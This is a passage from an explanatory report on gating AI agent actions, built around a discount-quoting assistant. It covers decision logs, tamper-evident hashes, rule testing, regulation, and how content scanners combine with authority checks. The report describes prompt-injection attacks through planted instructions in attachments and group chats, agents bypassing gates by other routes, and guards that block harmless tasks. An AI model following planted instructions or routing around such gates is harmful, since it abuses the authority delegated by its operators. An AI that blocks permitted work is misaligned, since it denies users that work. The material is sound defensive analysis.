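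Toyoda and colleagues also classified existing products, mostly from documentation and source code. Gateways were the largest group and have some of the narrowest coverage. The measurements are limited because the 15 actions use only four of the 15 paths. The results for the other paths come from reasoning about each arrangement. Guardscope also doesn't test the rules, so a "checked" action may have received the wrong answer.

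### Accidental ways round the gate

An agent can bypass a gate without anyone intending it. The quoting system may have a second interface, such as a bulk upload for annual price changes. An agent that can write programs may contact the system directly when its usual tool fails, or schedule a job that runs after the conversation ends. Someone may also have left a password from testing in the assistant's settings.

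To find such cases, the company can check each quote in its ledger for a matching decision in the gate's log. Starting from the log would miss quotes that have no decision recorded there. Matching is easier if the gate attaches a unique number to each call it allows and the quoting system stores that number with the quote.

| Ledger | Gate's log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Quote at $17,000 | No entry | The quote went through another interface |
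| Quote at $17,000 | Allowed at $18,000 | Something changed the price after the check |
| Quote at $17,000 | Denied | The gate was only logging, or the agent found another route |
| No quote | Allowed at $18,000 | The call failed, or the quote is in another system |

Comparing total quotes with total approvals would not show whether every quote was checked, because a day with 2,000 of each could include ten quotes that bypassed the gate and ten approved calls that failed.

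Shared accounts make this comparison much harder. If the assistant sometimes uses a salesperson's login, its quotes look like hers in the ledger. The unmatched entries then include both quotes she was entitled to issue and quotes that should have gone through the gate. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report for banks and other financial institutions, suggests giving each agent its own identifier. The quoting system could then reject any call from the assistant's account that lacks the gate's number, which would prevent the bypass rather than reveal it a month later.

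A promise in a chat message leaves no ledger entry, so this comparison can't detect it. To find such promises, the company has to keep the messages and check a sample of them.

### What a decision record must hold

For each decision, the record should let someone else work out what the result ought to have been. For the $17,000 quote, it might look like this:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
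| Proposal | Quoting assistant, for a named salesperson: item 12, customer 481, $17,000 |
| Trusted facts | List price $20,000, from the price system at 10:02; assistant's limit 10% |
| Rule version | Discount rules, version 14 |
| Result | Send to a sales manager, because the discount is 15% |
| Approver | A named sales manager with a 20% limit, who approved this quote at 10:41 |
| Executed action | Quote 7731, issued at $17,000 at 10:42 after a second check |

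The record should include the list price itself, because a link to the price system would show the current price, which may have changed since the decision. It should take the executed action from the quoting system's reply, since the assistant might report a failed quote as successful. The company should also record refusals so that it can look for requests that were wrongly blocked.

If the records are complete, software can apply version 14 to the recorded facts and check that the result matches the recorded one. It can do this for every decision the gate made, provided the gate is ordinary software and not a language model, which may give different results for the same facts.

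Recalculation alone would not reveal that a check used an outdated rule. Suppose the company cuts the assistant's discount limit from 10% to 8% at 9 a.m., but one of its three servers keeps using the old rule, version 14, until noon. That server allows a quote with a 9% discount, and recalculating with version 14 confirms the result. The error appears only when someone compares the version in the record with the register of rule changes, which lists version 15 as in force at the time.

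The company can also borrow guardscope's opening step. Every morning, it could send the gate a test request for a $13,000 quote, which nobody may approve, and confirm that the refusal appears in the log and that no quote went out. The second check would reveal within a day if someone had left the gate in log-only mode.

The Financial Stability Board suggests keeping more than this for agents, including prompt versions, model settings and the reasoning for each decision the agent makes alone. These records can help explain why the assistant proposed 15%, but they aren't needed to decide whether 15% was within authority. The model's account of its own reasoning is also not a trusted fact.

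### Tamper-evident logs

An auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the records. A common method uses a hash, a short code that software calculates from a piece of data and that changes if the data changes. Each entry in the log includes a hash that depends on the one before it:

new hash = H(previous hash, new record),

where H is the function that calculates the code. If someone changes record 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one.

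A person who controls the whole log can change record 500 and hide the change by recalculating every hash after it. The company therefore has to send the latest hash somewhere that person can't reach, for example to the auditor each evening. If someone later changes a record that the hash covers, or deletes the last few records of that day, the log will no longer match the auditor's copy of the hash. The auditor would not detect a change to that day's records made before the hash was sent.

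Even an unaltered log can be wrong. If the gate took the list price from an old brochure, the chain preserves the wrong price. The chain also can't reveal a decision that the gate never recorded.

How to build such logs for agents is still partly an open question. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to make agents log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof, verifiable way. They also ask how to tie each action to a person's authorisation so that nobody can later deny it.

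### Tests at every limit

Checking every decision and recording the results accurately is of little use if the rule is wrong. The decision table for the quoting assistant has four limits: discounts of 10%, 20% and 30%, and the $14,000 floor. Testing just below, at and just above each limit takes 12 requests.

| Limit | List price | One cent above | At the limit | One cent below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
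| 10% off | $20,000 | $18,000.01: allow | $18,000: allow | $17,999.99: sales manager |
| 20% off | $20,000 | $16,000.01: sales manager | $16,000: sales manager | $15,999.99: director |
| 30% off | $22,000 | $15,400.01: director | $15,400: director | $15,399.99: refuse |
| Floor | $18,000 | $14,000.01: director | $14,000: director | $13,999.99: refuse |

The list price drops to $18,000 in the last two rows to test the floor separately from the discount limit. At $20,000, a 30% discount and the floor both give $14,000, so the system would refuse $13,999.99 even if the company had forgotten to include the floor. At $18,000, $13,999.99 is only a 22.2% discount, so only the floor can cause the refusal.

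The expected results should again come from the policy's owner, not from the engineer who wrote the rule.

### Replaying past decisions

Replay, the method that exposed the backwards rule about overdue bills in NOMOS, also works on a company's own decision records. Before changing a rule, the company applies the new version to the facts of past decisions and lists the decisions whose results would change.

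Suppose the head of sales wants to cut the assistant's discount limit to 8%. Yesterday the assistant handled 2,000 quotes and escalated 120. Replaying those quotes with the new limit shows that another 160 had discounts above 8%, so managers would have had 280 to review. At three minutes each, that would take 14 hours instead of six. The head of sales can also read some of the 160 and judge whether a manager would have refused them.

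The estimate is probably too high because replay keeps the past proposals fixed, although a new rule changes what the assistant proposes. An assistant with an 8% limit would have offered some of those customers 8%, and they might have accepted.

Missing facts can prevent a company from replaying old decisions under a new rule. If the new rule gives Gold customers a higher limit and the old records don't include the customer's tier, looking it up now gives today's tier, which may differ from the tier at the time of the decision. A company that expects to revise its rules may want to record a few facts that the current version doesn't use.

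### 300 decisions and no violation

Only a person can find certain errors, such as a salesperson recording the wrong product or a manager approving a quote for a relative. Checking every decision by hand would take too long, so auditors check a sample.

Suppose a reviewer examines 300 randomly chosen quotes and finds no violation. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)^300. The highest rate that would still produce one at least 5% of the time satisfies

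(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%. At 2,000 quotes a day, a 1% rate would mean 20 violations a day. The upper limit after a clean sample of *n* quotes is about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes a clean sample of about 3,000 quotes. If the reviewer had found one violation among the 300, the upper limit would be about 1.6%.

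This calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every violation. In the studies of approval described earlier, people missed many errors. A reviewer who recognises only 60% of violations could find none in the sample even if the true violation rate were about 1.7%.

The result is also weak evidence about small groups within the sample. If the assistant escalates 6% of its quotes, a random sample of 300 will include only about 18 that a manager approved. Finding no violations among those 18 is consistent with a violation rate as high as 15% for escalated quotes. That group includes the large discounts, so the company should sample escalated quotes separately. Both samples should come from the ledger, because the gate's log doesn't include quotes that bypassed the gate.

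### Binding duties

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers of listed companies to assess their internal control over financial reporting every year, and auditors of larger companies must give their own opinion on it. The Act predates AI agents but makes no exception for them. If an agent's refunds and discounts could total enough to distort the accounts, the company probably has to include the gate that limits them in its assessment.

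*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Article 14 sets no authority thresholds, and it requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions.

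The European Union postponed these duties in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review, the Annex III uses include credit assessment. A bank's loan assistant may therefore come under Article 14, but one that offers discounts on industrial equipment probably won't.

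The duties apply to systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore run an older credit system for years without meeting Article 14, which gives it some reason to delay an upgrade.

### Guidance

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) is the closest guidance to the Sarbanes-Oxley duty. COSO is a private body whose 2013 framework many companies use to assess their financial controls. The 2026 publication applies that framework's 17 principles to generative AI and gives minimum expectations for controls. Its intended readers include external auditors. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* reports that the COSO publication groups AI by capability, including transaction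 processing and autonomous task execution. A company that already documents its controls in COSO's terms can add the gate to the same documents.

The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities, but its report is not binding and presents its 12 practices as a menu. Several of them deal directly with delegated authority. For agents that carry out financial transactions, the report suggests having one or two people approve transactions above a certain value, keeping an audit trail, and giving the agents no direct access to payment systems. It also suggests investigating reviewers who approve everything an agent recommends.

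The Financial Stability Board wants audit and testing to be independent of the team that built the system. It also describes banks that keep an inventory of their agents, listing each agent's tools and guardrails. An auditor could compare the tools in such an inventory with those behind the gate to help check coverage.

NIST's draft imposes no duties either. Booth and colleagues asked for comments until April 2026 and plan a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products. The project would begin with agents inside a company and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not initially cover a customer's purchasing agent bargaining with the quoting assistant over the $17,000.

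## How can authority checks and content scanning be combined?

An authority check and a content scanner can reach different results on the same request, which gives four possible cases. In this table, the quoting assistant may give up to 10% off a $20,000 item. The suspicious text is in a document attached to the customer's email and appears to be a planted instruction to offer a large discount.

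| Text | Proposed quote | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | $18,500, within the assistant's limit | Issue the quote |
| Clean | $17,000, beyond the limit | Send it to a sales manager |
| Suspicious | $18,000, within the limit | Hold the quote until it is clear whether the document affected the price |
| Suspicious | $17,000, beyond the limit | Hold the quote, report the document, and show the warning to any manager who reviews the request |

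In the last case, the gate stops the assistant from issuing the quote whether or not the scanner flags the document. In a similar example from Xebia, a planted instruction causes a model to try to approve a $2,000 expense with a tool limited to amounts below $50, and the gate blocks the call. But a $17,000 quote goes to a manager, who might approve it if she can't see the warning.

The third case is the hardest because the quote passes the authority check and the scanner's alert is probably false. At the rates in the earlier example (one attack per 1,000 messages, 95% detection and 1% false alarms), 2,000 quotes a day would produce about 22 alerts, only about two of them real. Blocking all 22 quotes would turn away about 20 genuine customers, but ignoring the alerts would let both attacks through if they stayed within the limit. The price doesn't distinguish them, since a genuine customer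 can also ask for 10% off.

A person could review the 22 quotes in just over an hour, at three minutes each. Alternatively, software could have the assistant prepare the quote again without the document. If the assistant still offers $18,000 because the customer asked for that price, the document probably made no difference.

### Five points of inspection

The customer's request passes five points where the company could inspect it:

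| Point | What a scanner looks for | What an authority check can do |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's email | Planted instructions, personal data | Establish who is asking |
| Attached document | Planted instructions | Record that the document is not a trusted source |
| Tool call: issue quote, item 12, $18,000 | Leaks or abuse in the covering message | Compare the discount with the limit and the price with the floor |
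| Tool's reply: quote 7731 issued | Planted instructions in returned text, such as a notes field | Record what the quoting system did |
| Message to the customer | Leaks, unsafe content | Compare any promise with the approved wording |

A gate can stop the quote only at the tool call, after the model has read the document. A planted instruction can affect the model's plans and replies before the model calls any tool, and *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) gives this as the reason for scanning text before the model reads it.

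The suspicious text is no longer visible in the tool call, which contains an item number and a price, neither of which looks like an attack. Taint tracking marks data from an untrusted source and passes the mark on to whatever the system derives from it, so the gate can take the source into account.

The simplest version marks the whole session as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted. If customers' emails counted as untrusted, this would be too broad for the quoting assistant, because nearly every session starts with one. The company could instead mark a session only when the assistant opens an attachment or a web page. More precise systems, such as those by Suresh and Gao and by Palumbo and colleagues, track individual values or messages. But when a model reads an email and a document and then proposes $18,000, software cannot easily determine which of them led to that price.

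Taint tracking also depends on labelling text correctly when it arrives. Zhao and colleagues tested OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, with five different models. All 15 attacks sent through group chats succeeded with every model. They found that the software passed messages from any group member to the model in the role meant for the user, while tool results had a separate role. A tracker that relied on those roles would have treated a stranger's message as the user's own request.

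### Two separate checks

The simplest way to combine the checks is to run them independently and let either one block the action. Netskope's *Governing Agentic AI at the Decision Point* describes this arrangement. AWS's policy engine decides whether an agent may call a tool with specific inputs, and guardrails inspect the content of prompts and tool responses. Netskope sells the guardrails, so it has a reason to recommend using both.

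Each check can have its own team, and a mistake in one doesn't weaken the other. This works well in all four cases except the third, where every false alarm from the scanner blocks a permitted quote. Independent blocking therefore suits alerts that are usually right or that concern serious harm, such as a password in an outgoing message. For ordinary injection alerts with a 9% chance of being real, it would cause many false blocks.

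### Scores inside the authority rule

The second design puts the scanner's score into the same set of rules as the discount limit. AWS announced this feature on 17 June in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). AgentCore's gateway can now use results from Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's content scanning service, to decide whether to allow a call. Guardrails can scan the inputs to each call and the output of each authorised action.

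This rule for the quoting assistant follows the form of an AWS example that looks for violent content. It forbids a quote if the covering message appears hateful:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"QuoteTool___issue_quote",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"quote-gateway"
) when guardrails {
  BedrockGuardrails::ContentFilter(["HATE"], [context.input.message])
    ["HATE"].confidenceScore.greaterThan(decimal("0.7"))
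};
```

When the assistant calls the quoting tool, the policy engine sends the `message` field to Guardrails, which returns a score between 0 and 1. The rule applies if the score is above 0.7. Since a forbid rule overrides any permit, a high score stops a quote that is within the discount limit. Together with the earlier rules, it gives these results:

| Call | Permit for up to 10% off | Price floor | Scanner rule | Result |
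|---|---|---|---|---|
| $18,500, score 0.05 | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply | Allow |
| $18,500, score 0.83 | Applies | Does not apply | Applies | Deny |
| $17,000, score 0.05 | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Deny |

The two refusals need different responses. The assistant can rewrite an abusive message, but only a manager or director can approve the $17,000 price. Jinno (2026) found in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* that the refusal message includes the name of the scanner rule that caused it. The software could use that name to choose the response.

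Jinno's demonstration also shows how adding a scanner could accidentally remove an authority limit. AgentCore denies any call that no rule permits, so a new gateway with only a scanner rule would block all calls. Jinno therefore added a rule that permits everything, to let harmless requests through. That rule was fine for a demonstration, but copying it into the quoting gateway would allow the $17,000 quote, because one matching permit is enough. Only the price floor and the scanner would still restrict quotes. A company that already has permits for its tools should add only the scanner's forbid rule.

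The score also makes the decision less predictable. Jinno sent the same violent Japanese sentence four times, and the gateway blocked it three times. He suspects that the score varied around the threshold of 0.2, the default for unsafe content. An auditor recalculating such a decision would need the recorded score, because a new scan might give a different one.

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* recommends choosing the threshold from real traffic. The company can run only the scanner rule in log-only mode while still enforcing its other rules. Over several days or weeks, AWS reports the distribution of scores and the number of decisions the rule would have changed. If nobody has labelled the requests as harmless or malicious, the company can label samples of requests with high, middle and low scores, then estimate the misses and false alarms at different thresholds.

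A more basic limitation is that each rule scans only the text specified in it. The planted instruction was in the attachment, so scanning the covering message would probably miss it. The company could add a rule to the tool that opens attachments, using AgentCore's `suppressOutput` command, which withholds a tool's result if the result scores too high.

This works for opening a document but can cause problems for tools that change something. The scan happens after the action, so withholding the quoting tool's reply wouldn't cancel the quote. The assistant might assume the call had failed and repeat it. Jinno also found that the gateway could not scan replies that an agent sends piece by piece, and that it refused all of them.

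### Reducing authority after an alert

The third design treats an alert as a reason for caution and lets it reduce the assistant's authority. For example, the limit could fall from 10% to 5% when the assistant has read a suspicious document:

| Design | Flagged quote at $19,500 | Flagged quote at $18,000 | If the scanner stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | Blocked | Blocked | The company must choose between blocking everything and skipping the scan |
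| Score in the rule | Blocked if the call contains the flagged text | Blocked if the call contains the flagged text | AgentCore refuses the calls it cannot scan |
| Reduced authority | Issued | Sent to a manager | The lower limit can apply to every quote |

This suits the third of the original four cases because a false alarm only delays larger discounts and doesn't stop small ones. However, a real attack can still obtain a discount of up to 5%, or $1,000 on this item, without anyone's approval. The company could set the lower limit to zero if it could not accept that loss.

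Content scanning should be able to reduce an assistant's authority but never increase it. In *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a risk assessment can make enforcement stricter but cannot authorise an action that the task and policy don't cover. If a low risk score raised the assistant's limit from 10% to 15%, an attacker would gain authority by avoiding detection.

AWS's rule language Dogwood can express much of this. According to AWS, one rule can combine a call's inputs, earlier events in the session and a scanner's score. A company could therefore forbid discounts above 5% when the score passes a threshold. AWS's example of an approval rule permits a sale of shares only if someone approved the same stock and number of shares within the last hour. A rule for quotes could similarly require an approval that matches the customer, item and price.

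As written, AWS's example doesn't mark an approval as used, so one approval could support two identical sales within the hour. The company would need to add a limit of one sale per approval.

A new session also starts with no history, so a rule that requires an earlier approval will refuse the quote, which is safe. But a rule that blocks quotes after an earlier alert will allow it, because the new session has no record of the alert. The company should therefore store warnings about a customer or document outside the session.

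### Adding scanners and people to a gate

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) compared combinations of gates, scanners and human approval in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*. They wrote 13 tasks with 12 tools, including some that send email, delete files and change industrial settings. Their strictest gate allows only the actions a task needs and stops confidential data from leaving. The scanning setup marks untrusted text for the model and uses an extra model call to detect attacks.

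Most of the experiments simulated the models' behaviour. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded after one attempt, and the share that succeeded when the model always obeyed the attacker and kept trying different versions.

| Protection | One attempt | Model that always obeys the attacker | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Scanning | 7% | 100% | 96% |
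| Gate | 3.9% | 23.1% | 98% |
| Gate and scanning | 0.3% | 23.1% | 93% |
| Gate and approval of severe actions | 4% | 23.1% | 97% |
| Gate, approval and taint tracking | 1% | 8.7% | 97% |
| Approval and taint tracking, no gate | 18% | 100% | 99% |

Adding scanning to the gate prevented most of the remaining single attacks but made no difference in the worst case. The worst-case result follows largely from the setup, because a model that always obeys the attacker also ignores warnings in its prompt. It still shows why a company should not use a good average detection rate to predict what a persistent attacker can do.

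All the attacks that got past the gate used permitted actions. For example, an agent allowed to write a report put false information in it, or an agent allowed to send an email included a harmful link. More checks on the tool's inputs could not stop these attacks. With NOMOS, agents likewise followed planted instructions to pay recipients whom the policy allowed.

Requiring a reviewer to approve severe actions added nothing because the gate already blocked every severe attack. Taint tracking helped because it also sent less severe actions to a reviewer when the session contained untrusted text. A company should therefore use reviewers for questions the gate cannot answer, such as whether a permitted 10% discount came from the customer's request or a planted instruction.

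The extra reviews would take a lot of time. This combination generated 0.57 approval requests per harmless task, compared with 0.31 when only severe actions needed approval. At the same rate, a quoting assistant handling 2,000 quotes a day would need 1,140 reviews a day, or 57 hours of work at three minutes each. The simulation assumes that 40% of harmless tasks involve untrusted text and marks the whole session as untrusted when they do, so more selective tracking could considerably reduce the number of reviews.

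The simulation's assumptions about reviewers are also optimistic. Its reviewers recognise 90% of bad actions at first, although tiredness and repeated requests lower that share. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command. A company with real reviewers may therefore see a much smaller improvement than the simulated fall from 23.1% to 8.7%.

Without a gate, a model under the attacker's control could keep requesting approval until a reviewer mistakenly allowed a severe action, which happened in 100% of tasks. Allowing only one approval request per task and automatically refusing the rest cut that share to 17.3%. This limit takes little effort to add, but the gate prevented all severe actions in the simulation without any reviewers.

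Aljumaily and colleagues also tested the gate and scanners with two real Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They ran 156 attacks for each model and setup.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded with no protection | 66% | 86% |
| With scanning only | 10% | 0% |
| With the gate only | 1.3% | 7.7% |
| With both | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless tasks completed with the gate only | 71% | 99% |
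| Harmless tasks completed with both | 44% | 100% |

All 14 attacks that passed the gate came from the same task, in which the agent could write a false report. Scanning stopped these too, but it greatly reduced the smaller model's useful work. The attacks did not adapt to the defences, so stopping all of them is little evidence of protection against an attacker who can study the scanner. The researchers used the same permitted actions for the gate and for scoring, a weakness this study shares with several earlier ones. Nobody has yet tested this system's approval and taint tracking with real models.

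### AIRGuard and LivePI

AIRGuard checks whether the user's task or a trusted policy authorises an action, then considers where the instruction came from and what the action might do. It can allow an action, ask the user, inspect the action more closely, run it in isolation or block it. Qin and colleagues tested it on 100 malicious and 50 harmless tasks involving files, code, finance, law and telecoms. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini as the agent, they found:

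| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 22% | 86% |
| AIRGuard's policy in the prompt | 17% | 86% |
| AIRGuard as a runtime guard | 4% | 75% |

A language model judged that AIRGuard had clearly overreacted in 6% of the harmless tasks, which accounts for about half of the 11-point drop in completed tasks. In other cases, AIRGuard may have blocked a step the agent needed without refusing the whole task, and some of the drop could be chance.

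The trade-off was worse with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted most attacks without AIRGuard. Adding AIRGuard cut successful attacks from 7 to 1 out of 100, but completed tasks fell from 45 to 36 out of 50. If only one request in 1,000 were an attack, AIRGuard would prevent about one successful attack in every 17,000 requests, while roughly 3,000 more harmless tasks would go uncompleted. This could make sense for large payments but probably not for ordinary discounts.

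Two competing systems completed even fewer tasks. MELON runs the agent again with the user's request hidden, to see whether outside text triggers the same tool calls. With GPT-5.4-mini, it reduced the attack success rate to 5% but also reduced the task completion rate to 52%. ARGUS, which checks whether trustworthy evidence supports the agent's decision, reduced these rates to 7% and 60%. These results come from AIRGuard's own paper, so an independent comparison would be useful.

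On another benchmark, 17 attacks got past AIRGuard in tests with two GPT models. In 11 of them, AIRGuard failed to recognise the decisive action as risky. It therefore has some of a scanner's weaknesses, even though it also applies firm rules about authority.

Zhao and colleagues tested a design that combines scanning and a gate more closely. The scanner searches prompts and retrieved text for known patterns but does not block anything. It sends its findings to the gate, which also takes into account the tool, its inputs and whether the session contains untrusted text. The gate then allows the call, blocks it or sends it to a person.

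The evaluation used 169 attacks on a real computer that had test accounts for email, chat and other services and a cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance. With GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.2% of the attacks succeeded without protection and none succeeded with it. On 123 harmless tasks, the gate sent eight of 899 tool calls to a person (0.89%) and blocked one (0.11%).

The result is encouraging but narrow. Zhao and colleagues added seven rules specifically for the resources in their test and say that the defence does not protect against attacks in general. They also count an attack as stopped when the gate sends it to a person, although a real reviewer might approve it. The interruption rate was low partly because many of the tools in the harmless tasks had no custom rule. Because the main result covers both layers together, it doesn't show how much the scanner contributed.

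### Combined error rates

Two checks can miss far fewer attacks than one, but only if they miss different attacks. Suppose a scanner misses 5% of attacks and an authority check misses 2%. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past both is

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If the scanner misses every attack that the authority check misses, 2% get through. Out of 10,000 attacks, 200 would succeed, compared with 10 if the misses were independent. The misses could also overlap less than they would by chance, in which case fewer than 0.1% would get through.

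More generally, the combined miss rate is

*m* = *a* × *s*,

where *a* is the share of attacks that the authority check misses and *s* is the share of those same attacks that the scanner misses. The scanner's overall miss rate is the wrong number for *s*. Attacks within the authority limit may use milder language, such as a request for the usual discount, so the scanner could miss more of them.

In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, the two checks were nearly independent. Scanning alone let through about a tenth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded (6.6% out of 62.8%). With the gate in place, scanning let through about a thirteenth of the remainder (0.3% out of 3.9%). But the simulation mostly assumed that a model's chance of obeying an attack did not depend on whether the gate would allow the action. A company can measure *s* directly by testing its scanner only on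 attacks that its authority check allows.

Both checks are also likely to miss the same cases if they depend on the same information. For example, if one language model is used both to classify documents as suspicious and to identify the source of a price for the gate, a single misinterpretation could cause both checks to fail.

False blocks add up when either check can stop a request. If the scanner wrongly blocks 1% of permitted requests and the authority check wrongly blocks 2%, together they wrongly block 2.98% if the errors are independent and 3% if they never overlap. With 2,000 permitted quotes a day, that is about 60 false blocks. If a scanner alert reduces authority instead of blocking the request, some of the scanner's false blocks become reviews, but the authority check's errors remain.

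### Delay and breakdowns

Scanning usually adds more delay than checking authority does. The gate in Palumbo and colleagues' test typically took less than a millisecond, while a scanner based on a language model needs another model call. If five scans ran in sequence and each took 300 milliseconds, the customer would wait an extra 1.5 seconds.

Some scans can run alongside other work. The company could scan the customer's email while the assistant looks up the product, as long as the gate waits for the result before issuing the quote. The company should still scan an attachment before the assistant reads it, since a late warning cannot undo the document's effect on the model. Skipping the scan when the authority check refuses a quote would save time, but a manager who later reviewed the quote would get no warning.

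Rules that depend on session history can also become slower. InfoQ (2026) reports that the time to evaluate a Dogwood rule can depend on the length of the event log. AWS provides a measure of this delay, so a company can check whether it increases during long conversations.

The company also has to decide what happens when a check stops working. If the authority check is unavailable, the assistant should issue no quotes, because passing the content scan doesn't authorize it to issue them. AgentCore also denies calls when it cannot run a scanner rule. Jinno discovered this when a single rule covering two model services caused the gateway to refuse every request to one of them. Writing a separate rule for each service fixed the problem.

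When the scanner fails, applying the lower discount limit to every quote would keep part of the service running. But if 800 of the 2,000 daily quotes had discounts above 5%, managers would have 40 hours of reviews to do. The company might let most of these quotes wait and review only urgent ones.

One check should not rely on another to cover its gaps. Aljumaily and colleagues found an example in a weaker gate that required human approval for severe actions and used taint tracking to send people further requests. Raising the severity threshold for approval saved work and did little harm while the tracking worked. When the tracking failed, severe actions got through in 7.7% of attacks with the higher threshold and 1.7% with the lower one.

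### Who owns each rule

AWS says AgentCore's policies let security, compliance and operations teams set rules without changing an agent's code. It doesn't mention sales teams, although the head of sales is responsible for the discount limit.

The security team can own the scanner's thresholds and decide which sources are untrusted. Engineers can make sure the software passes on the right labels. Security and sales both need to agree on the rule that cuts the discount limit to 5% after an alert, because it uses a scanner's result to change delegated authority. If the scanner rule and the normal discount limit are written separately, each team can change its own rule without editing the other's.

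Even so, a change by one team can create work for the other. If a lower scanner threshold raised the share of quotes flagged from 1% to 3%, the number of flagged quotes would rise from 20 to 60 a day. Before making the change, the security team could run the new threshold in log-only mode and tell the head of sales how many more quotes managers would have to review.
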